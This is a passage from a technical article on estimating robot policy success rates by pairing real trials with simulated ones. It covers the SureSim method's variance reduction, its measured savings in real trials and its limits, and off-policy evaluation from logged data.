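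If every real success is also a simulated one, the gap is −1 in 15% of scenes and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 0.052. If real and simulated results are unrelated, their variances add up to 0.24 + 0.1875 = 0.4275, and the standard error is 0.093. The last column below gives a 95% lower bound from a normal approximation when the estimate happens to be exactly 60%:

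| Data used | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 0.069 | 50 | 49% |
| With simulation, every real success also a simulated one | 0.052 | 88 | 51% |
| With simulation, results unrelated | 0.093 | 27 | 45% |

When simulated and real results are unrelated, the evaluator would have done better to ignore her simulator. Using it helps only if the correlation between real and simulated results in the same scene exceeds about 0.46. At that threshold, the simulated robot must succeed in about 91% of the scenes where the real robot succeeds, compared with 75% by chance. This is a different correlation from the one in the ranking studies. A world model can rank eight policies perfectly without being able to predict which scenes a given policy will fail in.

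Running more simulations would help little. Even an unlimited number would lower the standard error in the favourable case only from 0.052 to 0.050, because the 50 paired trials limit how precisely the evaluator can estimate the gap.

When the simulated and real scores are unrelated, she could avoid the loss by scaling the simulated scores down according to how well they track the real ones, as with a control variate, but she has to estimate the scale from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a published method of this kind and found that its intervals could contain the true value less often as they added simulations. SureSim leaves the scores unscaled and uses betting-based bounds, which are valid for any number of trials as long as the scores lie in a known range. Its main version also combines the paired and additional scores into one sample and computes a single interval.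 The two-part form above needs one interval for the gap and another for the simulations, and adding them makes the result somewhat wider than necessary.

### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator, not a video model, and built a three-dimensional model of each object from a single photograph. They used the same random seed in paired real and simulated runs to make them match better. They also averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions, because tiny differences in placement can change the outcome of a single trial.

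The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulations, SureSim's 90% intervals were 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than an evaluator would need to reach the same width without simulation.

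The second policy was π₀, a general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned on seven objects. Over four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. Without the fourth position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05, and no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. The fourth position was harder both in reality and in simulation, and most of the useful correlation evidently came from this difference. Within the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which objects the robot would fail to handle.

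An evaluator can estimate the correlation from her first few dozen pairs before running thousands of simulations, although an estimate from so few pairs is uncertain. If she looks at both the SureSim interval and the interval from real trials alone before choosing between them, she is again picking the more favourable of two results. Badithela and colleagues offer a variant that accounts for this by dividing the error rate between the two intervals.

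The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator chooses the scenes. In these experiments the additional simulated objects came from an online collection, because no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists. Badithela and colleagues removed objects unlike the real ones, but the two sets can still differ, and the 60 paired trials do not correct for that difference. They name video world models as a promising next step and call for measurements of how well paired results agree. Until such measurements exist, the 20 to 25% saving has been shown only for carefully matched physics simulation. A video model that predicts individual trials less accurately would give a smaller saving or none.

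### The same correction from logged data

SureSim requires running the new policy, which off-policy evaluation usually tries to avoid. An evaluator with only logged records cannot observe the gap between real and simulated results for the new policy, but can estimate it by weighting the old policy's records, which gives a doubly robust estimate. In SureSim, every trial has a weight of 1 because the new policy was in control.

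*PERRY: Policy Evaluation with Confidence Intervals using Auxiliary Data* (2025) addresses how to add auxiliary data, such as simulated episodes, to logged records and still get a valid confidence interval. The auxiliary data may be biased, so the evaluator has to use the logged records to correct for the bias.

The machine example shows how much harder that is. Correcting the working-or-broken model with coin-flip records took about 4,500 recorded shifts to reach a standard error of 0.25. Returns under the always-fast policy have a standard deviation of 3.0, so an evaluator who could run that policy would need only about 150 shifts, a thirtieth as many, to reach the same standard error without any model.

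Logged records are far less useful for many robots, because a deterministic policy with continuous actions gives nearly every record a weight of zero. An evaluator who adds noise to the policy to avoid this is evaluating a different policy, which can perform very differently. In the LIBERO results above, the smallest amount of added noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate from about 0.67 to 0.09.
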